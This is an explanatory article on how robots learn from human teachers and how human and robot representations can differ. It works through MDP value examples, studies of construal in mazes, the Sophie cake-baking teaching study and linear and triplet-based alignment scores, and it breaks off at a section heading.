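# Human mental models, robot representations, and whether abstractions should guide robot learning

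## Background: how robots learn from people, and what a representation is

In robot learning, a robot acquires its behaviour from data or from its own trial and error, instead of from a program an engineer wrote in full. Much of the data comes from people. Someone might guide the robot's arm through a task, push it away from a vase, pick the better of two attempts, or tell the robot what to do. People who teach this way rely on a mental model, which is a set of beliefs about the task, the learner and how the world responds to actions. They use these beliefs to predict and to teach.

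The robot has no access to those beliefs. It has camera images and joint angles, and perhaps a list of measurements that an engineer picked or a long vector of numbers inside a neural network. A representation is the description of a situation that a person or a robot uses to evaluate it and choose actions. The human's representation is usually written φ_H and the robot's φ_R. For example, the owner of a robot that carries a coffee mug across a room may care whether the mug stays upright and how close it comes to the laptop, while φ_R may contain the mug's tilt and the length of the path but nothing about laptops. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that the standard learning methods assume that φ_H and φ_R match, and that nobody should expect them to match outside the laboratory.

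### States, actions and values

Much of this research describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the robot is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines an MDP by six parts: the set of states, the set of actions, the reward function R, the transition function T (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1, and the probability of starting in each state.

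"Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, so knowing the earlier history wouldn't improve the prediction. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto point out that this is a restriction on the state, not on the world, because the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a robot's battery can run flat, for example, the state must include its charge level.

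A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Its value in a state, V(s), is the total reward the robot can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy, with a reward k steps away discounted by a factor of γ^k. The Q-value of an action is the expected total if the robot takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards.

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

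Sutton and Barto give a small example, a recycling robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is just its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, the robot collects nothing, gets a reward of −3 because someone has to rescue it, and starts again with a high battery. The textbook leaves the other quantities as letters, so suppose that a search brings in 2.8 cans on average if the battery lasts, and that waiting brings in 1. Suppose also that searching with a high battery leaves it low half the time, that searching with a low battery runs it out half the time, and that γ is 0.8.

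The policy "search when high, recharge when low" has a value of 10 in the high state and 8 in the low state. These values are consistent with each other. From high, the robot gets 2.8 now plus 0.8 times the average of 10 and 8, which makes 10. From low, recharging earns nothing now and 0.8 × 10 = 8 later. The other Q-values in the low state are 7.4 for waiting (1 + 0.8 × 8) and 7.1 for searching. Waiting earns more on this step, but recharging has the higher value because it returns the robot to the high state. In the high state, searching (10) beats waiting (9), so no change of action improves the policy, and it is optimal. If γ is lowered to 0.4, future rewards count for so much less that waiting becomes the best action in the low state.

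A learning robot starts without T or R. Reinforcement learning methods find a good policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. An engineer can write the reward for the cans example in one line, but hardly anyone could write down the reward for tidying a kitchen the way its owner likes it, so information about the reward also has to come from people.

### What each kind of teaching tells the robot

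In imitation learning, the robot fits a policy to the actions a person demonstrated. In reward learning, it treats the person's input as evidence about the reward they have in mind, then works out a policy for that reward. When the input is the person's own behaviour, this is called inverse reinforcement learning. According to Bobu and colleagues, imitation learning needs no model of how people behave, but it reproduces their mistakes and transfers poorly to changed conditions. They say reward learning transfers better but needs a lot of data and an assumed model of the human.

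Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply such a model, and it covers nearly every form of teaching. They treat each act of teaching as a choice from a set of options, sometimes explicit and sometimes only implied, and they translate each option into a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions of the robot. The person picks option c with probability

$$P(c)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_c)\big)$$

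where ξ_c is the trajectory that belongs to c, r is its reward, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ by one unit of reward, a person with β = 1 chooses the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. The robot then runs the formula backwards with Bayes' rule and shifts its belief towards rewards that would have made the observed choice likely.

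The robot's conclusions therefore depend on what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has a rug in the middle. The unknown reward has weights for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. In a comparison, the person picks one of two trajectories. If both end at the goal and the person picks the detour around the rug, the robot can rule out every reward that favors going on the rug. It learns nothing about the goal, because both trajectories reach it. In a demonstration, the person chooses from a much larger set, which includes every trajectory they could have shown. Some of those miss the goal and some graze the rug, so from one demonstration the robot also learns that reaching the goal is good and getting the rug dirty is bad.

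In a correction, a person pushes the robot while it is moving. The robot bends the rest of its path smoothly to fit the push, and infers that the person prefers this path to the ones other pushes would have produced. The end points stay fixed, so a correction doesn't reduce the robot's uncertainty about the goal. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds a variant in which the person moves something in the scene instead of pushing the robot.

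A person can teach a robot by rewarding its behaviour with +1 or −1, or perhaps a score out of ten. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, rather than on an absolute scale. If so, a −1 means "worse than the trajectory I had in mind", and the robot needs some estimate of that trajectory to use the feedback.

An instruction narrows the options to the trajectories that fit the words, but here too a literal reading can mislead. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have asked for that. The robot therefore has to consider what else the person could have said. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) also counts description as a form of teaching. A description is a judgement that applies to a whole class of situations and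 actions, whereas a rating covers a single attempt.

In small experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative form of feedback at the start and comparisons were the most informative later, for fine-tuning. Metz and colleagues trained agents from six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. Descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. That ranking may not carry over to human teachers, because a program generated all the feedback from the simulator's true reward. Its "descriptions" were average rewards over clusters of the same state and action variables that the learner used, so the simulated teacher shared the robot's representation exactly, which no human teacher does.

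Recent large robot models depend mostly on demonstration and instruction. A vision-language-action model turns camera images, a command in words and readings of the robot's own body into motor commands. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), developers train most of these models by supervised learning on images, language and actions, commonly starting from a network pretrained on web-scale images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces the growth of the training data from tens of thousands of episodes of people steering robots remotely to tens of thousands of hours of experience from many robots. Human video, simulation and the robots' own attempts supplement this data, and some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards.

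### World, observations, representation

In an MDP, "state" can mean almost anything. Sutton and Barto allow both direct sensor readings and symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room, and they call the choice between such representations "more art than science". We need finer distinctions to talk about a person and a robot who face the same situation.

Bobu and colleagues use "state" only for the actual condition of the world, in principle down to its atoms, which nobody sees in full. The robot observes the world through sensors, which give it joint angles, images with colour and depth, and estimated positions of objects. The person observes it through eyes and ears. Each then computes a representation from the history of those observations and uses it to judge the situation and choose an action. For example, someone who wants to know whether two unfamiliar objects have the same shape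 will look at both from several angles and use these observations to build a rough three-dimensional picture, which is the person's representation, φ_H.

φ_H and φ_R can therefore differ even when the person and the robot watch the same event and the robot's sensors pick up everything that matters. It also follows that the robot computes values and Q-values over φ_R, whatever else is true of the world. In the recycling example, φ_R is a single bit, high or low, though the office contains much more.

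Bobu and colleagues sort robot representations into four kinds:

- Raw observations go into learning as they are, which discards nothing but can require thousands of demonstrations for each task.
- A feature set is a list of measured aspects, such as the distance from the gripper to the table, which people can read and which lacks whatever its designer forgot.
- A learned embedding is a vector into which a neural network has compressed the observations, and its separate numbers need not correspond to anything a person would name.
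- A graph has things or subtasks as its nodes and relations such as "on top of" as its edges, which makes it easy to read and laborious to build.

People also simplify, often far more drastically. Abel describes a hiker returning to a tent who could think about the route step by step, tree by tree, or as six places connected by paths (formally, a state abstraction). Six places may be enough for finding the tent, but they don't help the hiker avoid slipping on the bridge.

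### A household robot and its teacher

In *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) devised a small task to test a learning method that tolerates faulty advice. In this task, the person's description clearly doesn't match the robot's situation. A robot moves around a house laid out as a grid and has to reach a marked spot behind a locked door. There are several keys, but only the red one opens the door. The battery does not last for the whole job, so the robot has to visit the charging dock on the way. The robot succeeds by picking up the red key, recharging at the dock, opening the door and going to the destination, in that order. It is rewarded only at the destination, which makes the task hard to learn by trial and error alone, because a robot that gets three of the four steps right receives the same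 reward as one that does nothing.

A person who knows the house can help by explaining how to do the job. In this setting, the explanation is a symbolic plan description built from fluents, which are yes-or-no facts such as "has a key" or "the door is open". Each action has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which hold afterwards. For instance, opening the door requires "has a key" and makes "the door is open" true. The person gets three things wrong in the description.

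| What the person believes | How the house works | What a robot gets from following the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Any key opens the door | Only the red key does | It picks up the nearest key, which is the wrong one |
| Nothing about a battery | The robot must recharge before it opens the door | It opens the door and has no charge left to go on |
| The door stays ajar once the robot is inside | The door shuts behind the robot | It pursues a situation (inside, door ajar) that never occurs |

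In their experiments, Guan and colleagues split these errors across two versions. In the first, the person knows about the dock but thinks any key fits. In the second, the person knows about neither the recharging nor the lock, and describes only two actions, going through the door and then going to the destination. Both versions include the mistake about the door staying ajar.

These errors wouldn't matter much if the learner were a house guest, who would try another key if the first didn't turn and wouldn't need charging. The description is reasonable for the learner the person has in mind, but the actual learner is different.

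Suppose the robot in the MDP is at the door with the red key in its gripper and a nearly empty battery. Opening the door immediately has a Q-value of zero, because the robot would stop there and never collect its reward. Going to the dock first has a positive Q-value. The full state includes the battery level, but the person's fluents are the same whether the robot is charged or not, so they can't capture this difference however carefully they are applied. Still, the person is right that the robot needs a key to open the door and must go through the door to reach the destination, and a robot without help might take a very long time to learn this.

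How do differences like these between φ_H and φ_R affect a robot's learning? Should the simpler of the two descriptions, which is partly wrong but still informative, guide that learning at all?

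## What a human trainer has in mind

The person who described the locked house made two kinds of mistake. Leaving out the colour of the key and the battery was a mistake about which things matter, and expecting the door to stay ajar was a mistake about how the world behaves. A trainer also has beliefs about how the learner learns, and these can be wrong even if the trainer knows the house perfectly. For example, someone might praise a robot to encourage it when the robot's program treats all praise as a score for its last action.

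### Choosing what to think about

Someone planning a walk across a cluttered living room thinks about the coffee table in the way and ignores the books on the shelf. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "construal" for the simplified version of a task that a person plans with, and proposes a rule for which construal a sensible person would choose.

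They describe a task as a collection of causes and effects, such as "walking into the couch stops you". A construal c is a subset of these. The person works out the best plan for a world in which only the effects in c exist, written π_c, and then carries it out in the real world, where all the effects exist. The value of representation, or VOR, of a construal is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

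where U(π_c) is the total reward the plan earns in the real task and |c| is the number of effects the person has to keep in mind. A plan that ignores the couch may look excellent in the planner's head, but it gets a low U because the planner trips over the couch. Ho and colleagues call the theory value-guided construal.

In an example maze with three obstacles, each step carries a penalty of 1 until the person reaches the goal. The middle route takes 8 steps, but obstacle A blocks it. The left route takes 10 steps, but obstacle B blocks it further along. The right route takes 14 steps and is open, with obstacle C beside it. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues used, the penalties for those 14 steps total 13.1. If a plan ignores an obstacle that blocks its route, the person following it keeps pushing against the obstacle forever, and the discounted penalties add up to 100.

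| Obstacles in mind | Plan | Result | U(π_c) | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Middle | Stuck at A | −100 | −100 |
| A | Left | Stuck at B | −100 | −101 |
| B | Middle | Stuck at A | −100 | −101 |
| A and B | Right | Reaches the goal | −13.1 | −15.1 |
| A, B and C | Right | Reaches the goal | −13.1 | −16.1 |

Each of the three remaining construals adds C to one of the first three rows, which lowers the VOR by 1 and changes nothing else. The best construal is therefore A and B. The person never goes near B, but has to think about it to know that the left route is no good.

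People don't always find the best construal, so the model gives each construal a probability proportional to exp(VOR/0.1). A construal whose VOR is one unit higher is about 22,000 times as likely. The model therefore predicts that people will almost always have A and B in mind here and almost never C.

### Testing the theory in mazes

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles apiece. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the probability the model predicted.

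To test whether people were simply remembering the obstacles they passed, Ho and colleagues ran a version in which the obstacles vanished at the first step, so participants had to plan the whole route in advance. The result was similar. They also designed mazes with obstacles like B, which affect the choice of route but lie far from the best path. In a recall test on these mazes, 78 participants saw two obstacles, only one of which had been in the maze, and said which one it was and how sure they were. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

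Two control groups took the same recall test without planning a route. One group only looked at the maze patterns, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. Value-guided construal still helped explain the planners' answers after Ho and colleagues accounted for both groups' answers. In another version, participants saw an empty maze and had to hover the mouse over an obstacle to reveal it. They were more likely to hover over obstacles the model rated as relevant, and they hovered over those obstacles for longer.

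Ho and colleagues compared value-guided construal with ten rival predictors, including two search algorithms and several simple distances. They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time to see how much worse the fit became. For awareness in the first two experiments, an obstacle's distance from the path mattered most and value-guided construal came second. In the first experiment, removing distance worsened the fit about twice as much as removing value-guided construal. Value-guided construal came first in the specially designed mazes and in the hovering experiments. The designed mazes are the better test because they contain relevant obstacles far from the path, for which the two explanations make different predictions.

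The theory has a problem as an account of what goes on in someone's head. To know which obstacles are safe to ignore, a person would have to check plans against the full maze, which is more work than including every obstacle from the start. Ho and colleagues computed their predictions by trying every subset of obstacles (128 subsets for seven obstacles), and they say this is not meant to describe how people choose which obstacles to include.

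*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that requires less computation. The person starts with almost nothing in mind, imagines moving along a route, and notices an obstacle only when it blocks the next imagined step. Then they replan, and over time they forget obstacles they no longer need. In the three-obstacle maze, someone who tries the middle route first will notice A, switch to the left, notice B, and end up on the right. Someone who happens to imagine the right-hand route first will reach the goal with none of the obstacles in mind.

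Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data with their just-in-time model. Its correlation with recall was similar to that of value-guided construal (0.95 against 0.93). The gap was wider for hovering, at 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other. They then ran an experiment where the theories make opposite predictions. Participants guessed which of five bins a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles touched the ball without changing which bin it landed in. Value-guided construal implies that people should leave these out, but people remembered them well. Across the obstacles tested, recall had a correlation of 0.84 with the just-in-time model and −0.65 with value-guided construal. This is strong evidence against value-guided construal as a description of what people end up thinking about, but in both theories people plan with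 only a few of the objects in front of them.

*How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, which combines a reanalysis of Ho and colleagues' data with a new experiment, found that people who are aware of one obstacle tend to be aware of its neighbours too, whether or not those are relevant. It also reports large differences between people, some of whom favoured one side of the maze whether or not the important obstacles were there. A robot that assumed the same construal for all its trainers would be wrong about many of them.

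### Sticking with an old construal

When people face a new problem, they partly reuse the way they construed earlier ones. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) studied this in two online experiments with 377 and 294 adults. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Ho describes the task as a series of mazes made of notched blocks. At first the notches were of little use, and people sensibly treated each block as solid. In later mazes the notches were shortcuts, but people tended to keep ignoring them.

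Ho, Cohen and Griffiths explain this by the effort of keeping details in mind and the effort of switching to a different way of seeing the problem. A model that included both accounted for people's good choices, bad choices and reaction times. Suppose a notch saves two steps per maze, and rethinking the blocks takes as much effort as three steps. Ignoring the notch is then better in a single maze, but over ten such mazes it adds 20 steps to avoid effort worth only three.

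A trainer could easily do the same. Someone who has taught several robots that can't open drawers may keep planning around closed drawers even when a new robot can open them. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were finding their own way through mazes and weren't teaching anyone.

The same gap limits all the maze results. Mazes are useful in the laboratory because every obstacle is in plain view and only blocks the way, so Ho and colleagues could list every possible construal and separate planning from looking. There is no such list for a kitchen, where a mug can be full, hot or fragile, and a trainer may think about the mug while overlooking any of these. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their displays were static, with a single object to track and at most a handful of relevant ones.

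The mazes were also easy. In the attention study, participants solved 95% of them in under 20 seconds, so a better construal had little room to improve their plans. They were even somewhat faster on trials where their awareness differed more from the model's predictions. We can reasonably conclude from the mazes that a trainer will think about a small part of the scene, and that the plan they imagine will strongly influence which part. The experiments don't show what the trainer of a physical robot typically leaves out, or how much those omissions hurt the robot's performance.

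### Expecting the wrong thing to happen

In Ho and colleagues' model, ignoring an obstacle amounts to believing that you can walk through it. The details a person leaves out therefore affect what they expect to happen. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues apply this to driving in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). They suggest that someone who learned to drive in southern California may habitually ignore ice, whereas someone from North Dakota looks out for it.

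In Banerjee and colleagues' simplified driving task, reaching the goal earns 100, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip, and a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. Suppose a patch of ice has a parked car on either side. A driver who ignores the ice expects to earn 100, but the real expected reward is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, leaving aside the small penalty for each move. Simulated drivers with a moderate habit of ignoring ice drove over one patch and avoided the next, and those with a strong habit drove over both. The main aim of the work was to infer what someone overlooks from how they drive, and it was tested on simulated drivers, not on people.

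People can also misjudge the things they do pay attention to. Chen and colleagues' physics simulator matched people's guesses about what a falling ball would hit only after they added random errors to the ball's starting position, the angle of each collision and the strength of the bounce. A trainer may know that the mug matters and still misjudge how far it will slide when the gripper nudges it.

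### Teaching a robot called Sophie

The best-known evidence on how people think about the learner comes from a computer game. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick things up, put them down, and use one thing on another. To bake the cake, Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had roughly 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

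Participants could train Sophie only by using the mouse to send her rewards between −1 and +1, whenever they liked. They could also click on an object to show that a reward was about that object, but the learning algorithm treated these rewards like any others. Participants had no training for the task, but they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they weren't all novices. All but one taught Sophie the task.

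Many participants used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything with it that deserved praise, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret the reward as advice to pick it up. Eight people gave less than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Some of this may have been confusion, because several participants said they never understood what the object rewards meant to her.

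Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the Q-value of each action in each state. After every action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way (here 30%) towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose all the estimates are zero and Sophie has just turned to face the shelf. The trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "take this one". The estimate for turning towards the shelf rises to 0.3, but the estimate for picking up the bowl, which the trainer meant to encourage, stays at zero.

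Participants also gave far more praise than blame. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most people already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so her improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, and some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

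Encouragement is risky with a learner that adds up rewards. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75. If a trainer gave her 0.5 at every step to keep her going, continuing forever would be worth 0.5/(1 − 0.75) = 2, twice as much as a single reward of 1 for finishing the cake.

The participants changed how they taught as they learned more about Sophie. Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to get bored and give less feedback over time, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they had realised their feedback was helping even when Sophie didn't react straight away. Some described her as improving in sudden jumps, which is roughly how Q-learning looks to an observer. Many also tried the object rewards early on, saw that they made no difference and stopped using them. Their increasingly accurate picture of Sophie didn't always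 lead to better teaching, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards.

One way to deal with this is to change the robot to suit the trainer. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let trainers guide Sophie's next action, and in a second user study Sophie's learning improved significantly on several measures. In her thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), Thomaz extended the work to modified versions of the game, played by 200 people, and to a physical robot, Leonardo. She found that a robot can learn more efficiently if it interprets praise and blame differently rather than as opposite ends of one scale.

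Eighteen people playing one cake-baking game are a narrow basis for claims about trainers in general, and the exact percentages probably depend on the game. The finding that people used rewards as advice is better supported, because it appeared in both their logged clicks and what they said afterwards.

### Is a simplified construal a mistake?

The person in the three-obstacle maze ignored C. By Ho and colleagues' standard this was the right thing to do, because thinking about C takes effort and doesn't improve the plan. But the standard depends on who carries out the plan. Suppose the person sends a robot along the right route, and the robot is wide enough to get caught on C. The construal takes the same effort as before, but its value drops from −15.1, when the person walked the route, to −102, because the robot gets stuck.

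There is still reason for a robot to ignore what its trainer ignores. A competent person has already sorted the relevant from the irrelevant, and a robot that started from scratch would have to rediscover this for every object in the house. The case is strongest when the robot does the job much as the person would. It's weaker if Chen and colleagues are right about how people form construals, since a person may then leave something out only because the route they imagined didn't pass it. Their falling-ball experiment also suggests caution about what trainers include, because people had objects in mind that made no difference to the result.

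The term |c| is also specific to the person. It stands for the effort of keeping things in mind, whereas a robot can easily store the positions of a hundred obstacles. Robots have other limits, such as the amount of data they need to learn what an object does, but there's no reason to expect those limits to require the same simplifications.

The notched blocks are a harder case. Ignoring the notches may be rational for someone who finds it tiring to rethink the problem, but a robot that copied that person would take a longer route every time to save its trainer a moment's thought. Most trainers wouldn't want that. Ho's article describes a classic puzzle in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks and some matches. They tend to miss the solution, which is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf, but they accept it as soon as they see it.

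That reaction suggests we can tell a useful simplification from an error by asking whether the person would change the plan if told what they had left out. Someone walking the maze would keep the same plan if told about C, but the person who described the locked house would add a stop at the charging dock if told about the battery.

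## What it means for the two representations to differ

A person may think "the mug is close to the laptop" while the robot stores a list of coordinates and joint angles. The two descriptions have no terms in common, so we can't compare them entry by entry. Bobu and colleagues instead propose asking whether someone could work out the person's description from the robot's, and how hard that would be.

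### A score for alignment

Let o_H be what the person has seen and heard so far, and o_R the robot's sensor readings over the same period. The person's representation turns o_H into a list of numbers, φ_H(o_H), and the robot's turns o_R into another list, φ_R(o_R). Bobu and colleagues define the alignment ψ of the two as

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H)=-\min_F\sum_{s}\big\|F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\big\|^2-\lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

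The matrix F estimates the person's numbers from the robot's. Each estimate is a weighted sum of the robot's numbers, using the weights that fit best. The recovery error is the sum of the squared errors of these estimates over all states (strictly, over all sequences of states). The last term subtracts a penalty λ for every number in the robot's representation. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means better alignment.

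The recovery error is meant to detect when the robot's representation lacks something the person cares about. It covers all states because a translation that works only in the training kitchen is of little use elsewhere. The penalty discourages irrelevant numbers in the representation, which may vary with the task by chance during training and then mislead the robot later.

Bobu and colleagues allow only weighted sums because they want φ_H to be easy to recover. The robot learns the translation from examples that a person has labelled, and learning a weighted sum usually takes far fewer examples than learning an arbitrary function. Bobu and colleagues also want people to be able to understand the representation, but they don't include a separate term for this. If the translation is accurate, the robot can show someone a few situations along with its estimates of φ_H, and the person can judge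 whether those estimates are right.

### A mug and a laptop

Suppose a robot carries a mug along a table, and its owner cares only about the distance between the mug and a laptop. We can compare a representation that contains only the mug's position with one that contains the positions of both objects. We measure positions from the left end of the table, in units of half a metre.

| Situation | Mug | Laptop | Distance (φ_H) | Best estimate from the mug alone | Best estimate from both |
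|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

With the mug's position alone, the best weight is 1/3. The squared errors are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, which add up to 1, so the score is −1 − λ. Situations 2 and 3 look identical to this robot, but the mug is right over the laptop in only one of them, so no translation could get both right. With both positions, the weights 1 and −1 give the distance exactly, and the score is −2λ.

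The robot with both positions therefore scores higher whenever λ is below 1. Bobu and colleagues use λ = 0.0001, which gives −0.0002 against −1.0001. With λ = 2, the robot with only the mug's position would score higher, at −3 against −4. The definition doesn't specify how large λ should be, and a suitable value depends on the units. If the owner thought in centimetres, the mug-only robot's error would be 2,500 instead of 1, while the penalty would stay the same.

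### Kinds of mismatch

The robot in the locked house can differ from its trainer in several ways, and they affect the score differently.

| Mismatch | Example in the house | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing aspect | The trainer thinks about the red key, but the robot registers only "holding a key" | Recovery error that no translation can remove |
| Superfluous aspect | The robot keeps track of the colour of the walls | A penalty of λ for each extra number |
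| Different grain | The trainer thinks in rooms and the robot in grid squares | Depends on which of them is finer |
| Awkward encoding | The trainer thinks about the distance to the dock, but the robot stores two pairs of coordinates | Recovery error, although the information is there |

A difference in level of detail does little harm if the robot's description is the more detailed one. Suppose the robot has a separate yes-or-no entry for each grid square. It can tell exactly whether it is in the hall by adding up the entries for the hall's squares, though having so many entries increases the penalty. But a robot that knows only which room it is in can't recover the square with any translation.

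An awkward encoding can raise the recovery error almost as much as missing information does. Suppose we add a fourth situation to the mug example, with the mug at 1 and the laptop at 2. The distance is 1 again, but subtracting the laptop's position from the mug's now gives −1. The two positions still determine the distance, since the robot only has to drop the minus sign, but no weighted sum can do that. With the best weights for all four situations, the recovery error is 1.38, compared with 1.40 for the robot that knows only where the mug is.

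An aspect is also "superfluous" only from the person's point of view. The original trainer in the locked house never thought about the battery, so the robot's battery reading doesn't help recover φ_H. Under the formula, the robot would score higher without the reading, even though it would then run out of power before reaching its destination. We therefore can't tell from a poor score which party should change. Bobu and colleagues recognise that a robot may know something useful that the person doesn't, and suggest that it should then teach the person. Value loss, the reward a robot loses by ignoring such an aspect, is a separate question.

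### Why complete observations can still be misaligned

A robot that works directly from camera images has all the information a person could see in them, but it still scores badly. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values. The distance from the mug to the laptop isn't a weighted sum of those values, because it depends on which pixels show the mug.

The problem is easy to miss with only a few images. With three, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the three correct distances exactly, because there are so many pixels. Those weights might rely on a shadow or a bright window, and they would probably fail on the next image. To rule out weights that fit only by chance, the robot needs a large and varied set of examples from people, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that users can supply one.

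Much shorter lists can cause the same trouble. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, gave a robot arm 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and the nearby objects, along with the orientation of its hand. They wanted it to learn features such as closeness to a laptop, which they defined as

$$\max\{0.3-\text{horizontal distance in metres},\,0\}$$

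This feature is zero beyond 30 centimetres and grows as the hand gets closer. The 27 numbers contain all the information needed to compute it. But the researchers found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together, which they attributed to spurious correlations, and they report results only for training on one or the other.

### Judging which situations are alike

Another definition needs no translation between the two lists. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, take three videos of a task and check whether the person and the robot agree about which are more alike. They describe a representation φ by the set of all triplets (i, j, k) for which

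$$d\big(\phi(o^i),\phi(o^j)\big)<d\big(\phi(o^i),\phi(o^k)\big)$$

where d is a measure of distance. In words, video i is more like j than like k. The closer the robot's set of triplets is to the person's, the better the alignment.

In the original three situations with the mug, the owner would say that 1 and 3 are the most alike, because the mug is equally far from the laptop in both. The mug-only robot would pick 2 and 3, which it can't tell apart. The robot that knows both positions would also pick 2 and 3. If we plot its two numbers for each situation as a point on a plane, situations 2 and 3 are 1 unit apart and situations 1 and 3 are 1.41 apart. This robot had no recovery error under the linear definition because F could weight the two positions as needed, but the triplet definition uses the robot's distances unchanged.

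The opposite can happen too. A robot that stores closeness, meaning 1 minus the distance, agrees with the owner on every triplet, but its recovery error is 2, even worse than the mug-only robot's. Recovering distance from closeness requires flipping the sign and adding 1, and a weighted sum can't add a constant. Letting F include a constant would solve this particular problem.

The triplet definition is practical because people can say which of two videos is more like a third, while hardly anyone could write down φ_H. There are infinitely many triplets, so Tian and colleagues have to work with a sample. Their first experiments, in a simple simulated world where the robot pushes objects to a goal, used 150 triplets and a simulated person who ranked the videos by reward. Ranking by reward isn't quite the same as judging resemblance, because it would treat a video in which the robot spills the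 coffee and one in which it knocks the laptop as alike if they were equally bad.

### The published measurements

Few researchers have measured alignment between representations. Bobu and colleagues found three comparisons, none of which includes graphs.

They credit Tucker, Zhou and Shah's *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* (2022) with finding that a supervised embedding can be up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. A neural network learns this embedding, or code, from human task data and side tasks. Tucker and colleagues define alignment by the squared distance between two parties' codes for the same input, relative to the average distance between codes for random pairs of inputs. This requires both codes as numbers, and Tucker and colleagues say they couldn't compute it for human partners. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a robot matched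 a person's own representation.

The second comparison comes from the robot arm that learned closeness to a laptop. When an expert taught the arm its features one at a time, the alignment error was a third of what it was when the arm learned from raw observations. This comparison uses the rewards the robot learned, so it measures the representations only indirectly. The researchers also wrote the "human" representation themselves, as one, two or three formulas like the one for the laptop.

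The advantage shrank when the features were noisy, either because the expert taught them in a less faithful simulator or because novices taught them. The novices were 12 people with technical backgrounds, recruited from a university campus, who used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random ones. Bobu and colleagues write in their main text that the error with noisy features was comparable to that with raw observations, but in their appendix they write only that the gap narrows when many features are noisy. Either way, the threefold improvement isn't assured with ordinary users.

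In the third comparison, φ_H consisted of four features of a robot-arm task. Embeddings learned with human supervision were better aligned than raw observations in most cases, but were poorly aligned when there was too little supervision. Embeddings learned without human supervision were no better aligned than raw observations for the arm, and sometimes slightly worse, but they did better in a simpler grid world.

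Bobu and colleagues recalculated the second and third comparisons with their own formula. At λ = 0.0001, the penalty for a list of 27 numbers is only 0.0027, so these results depend almost entirely on recovery error. They somewhat support the idea that human guidance about the representation helps, but they barely test whether a smaller representation is better.

### Problems with the definition

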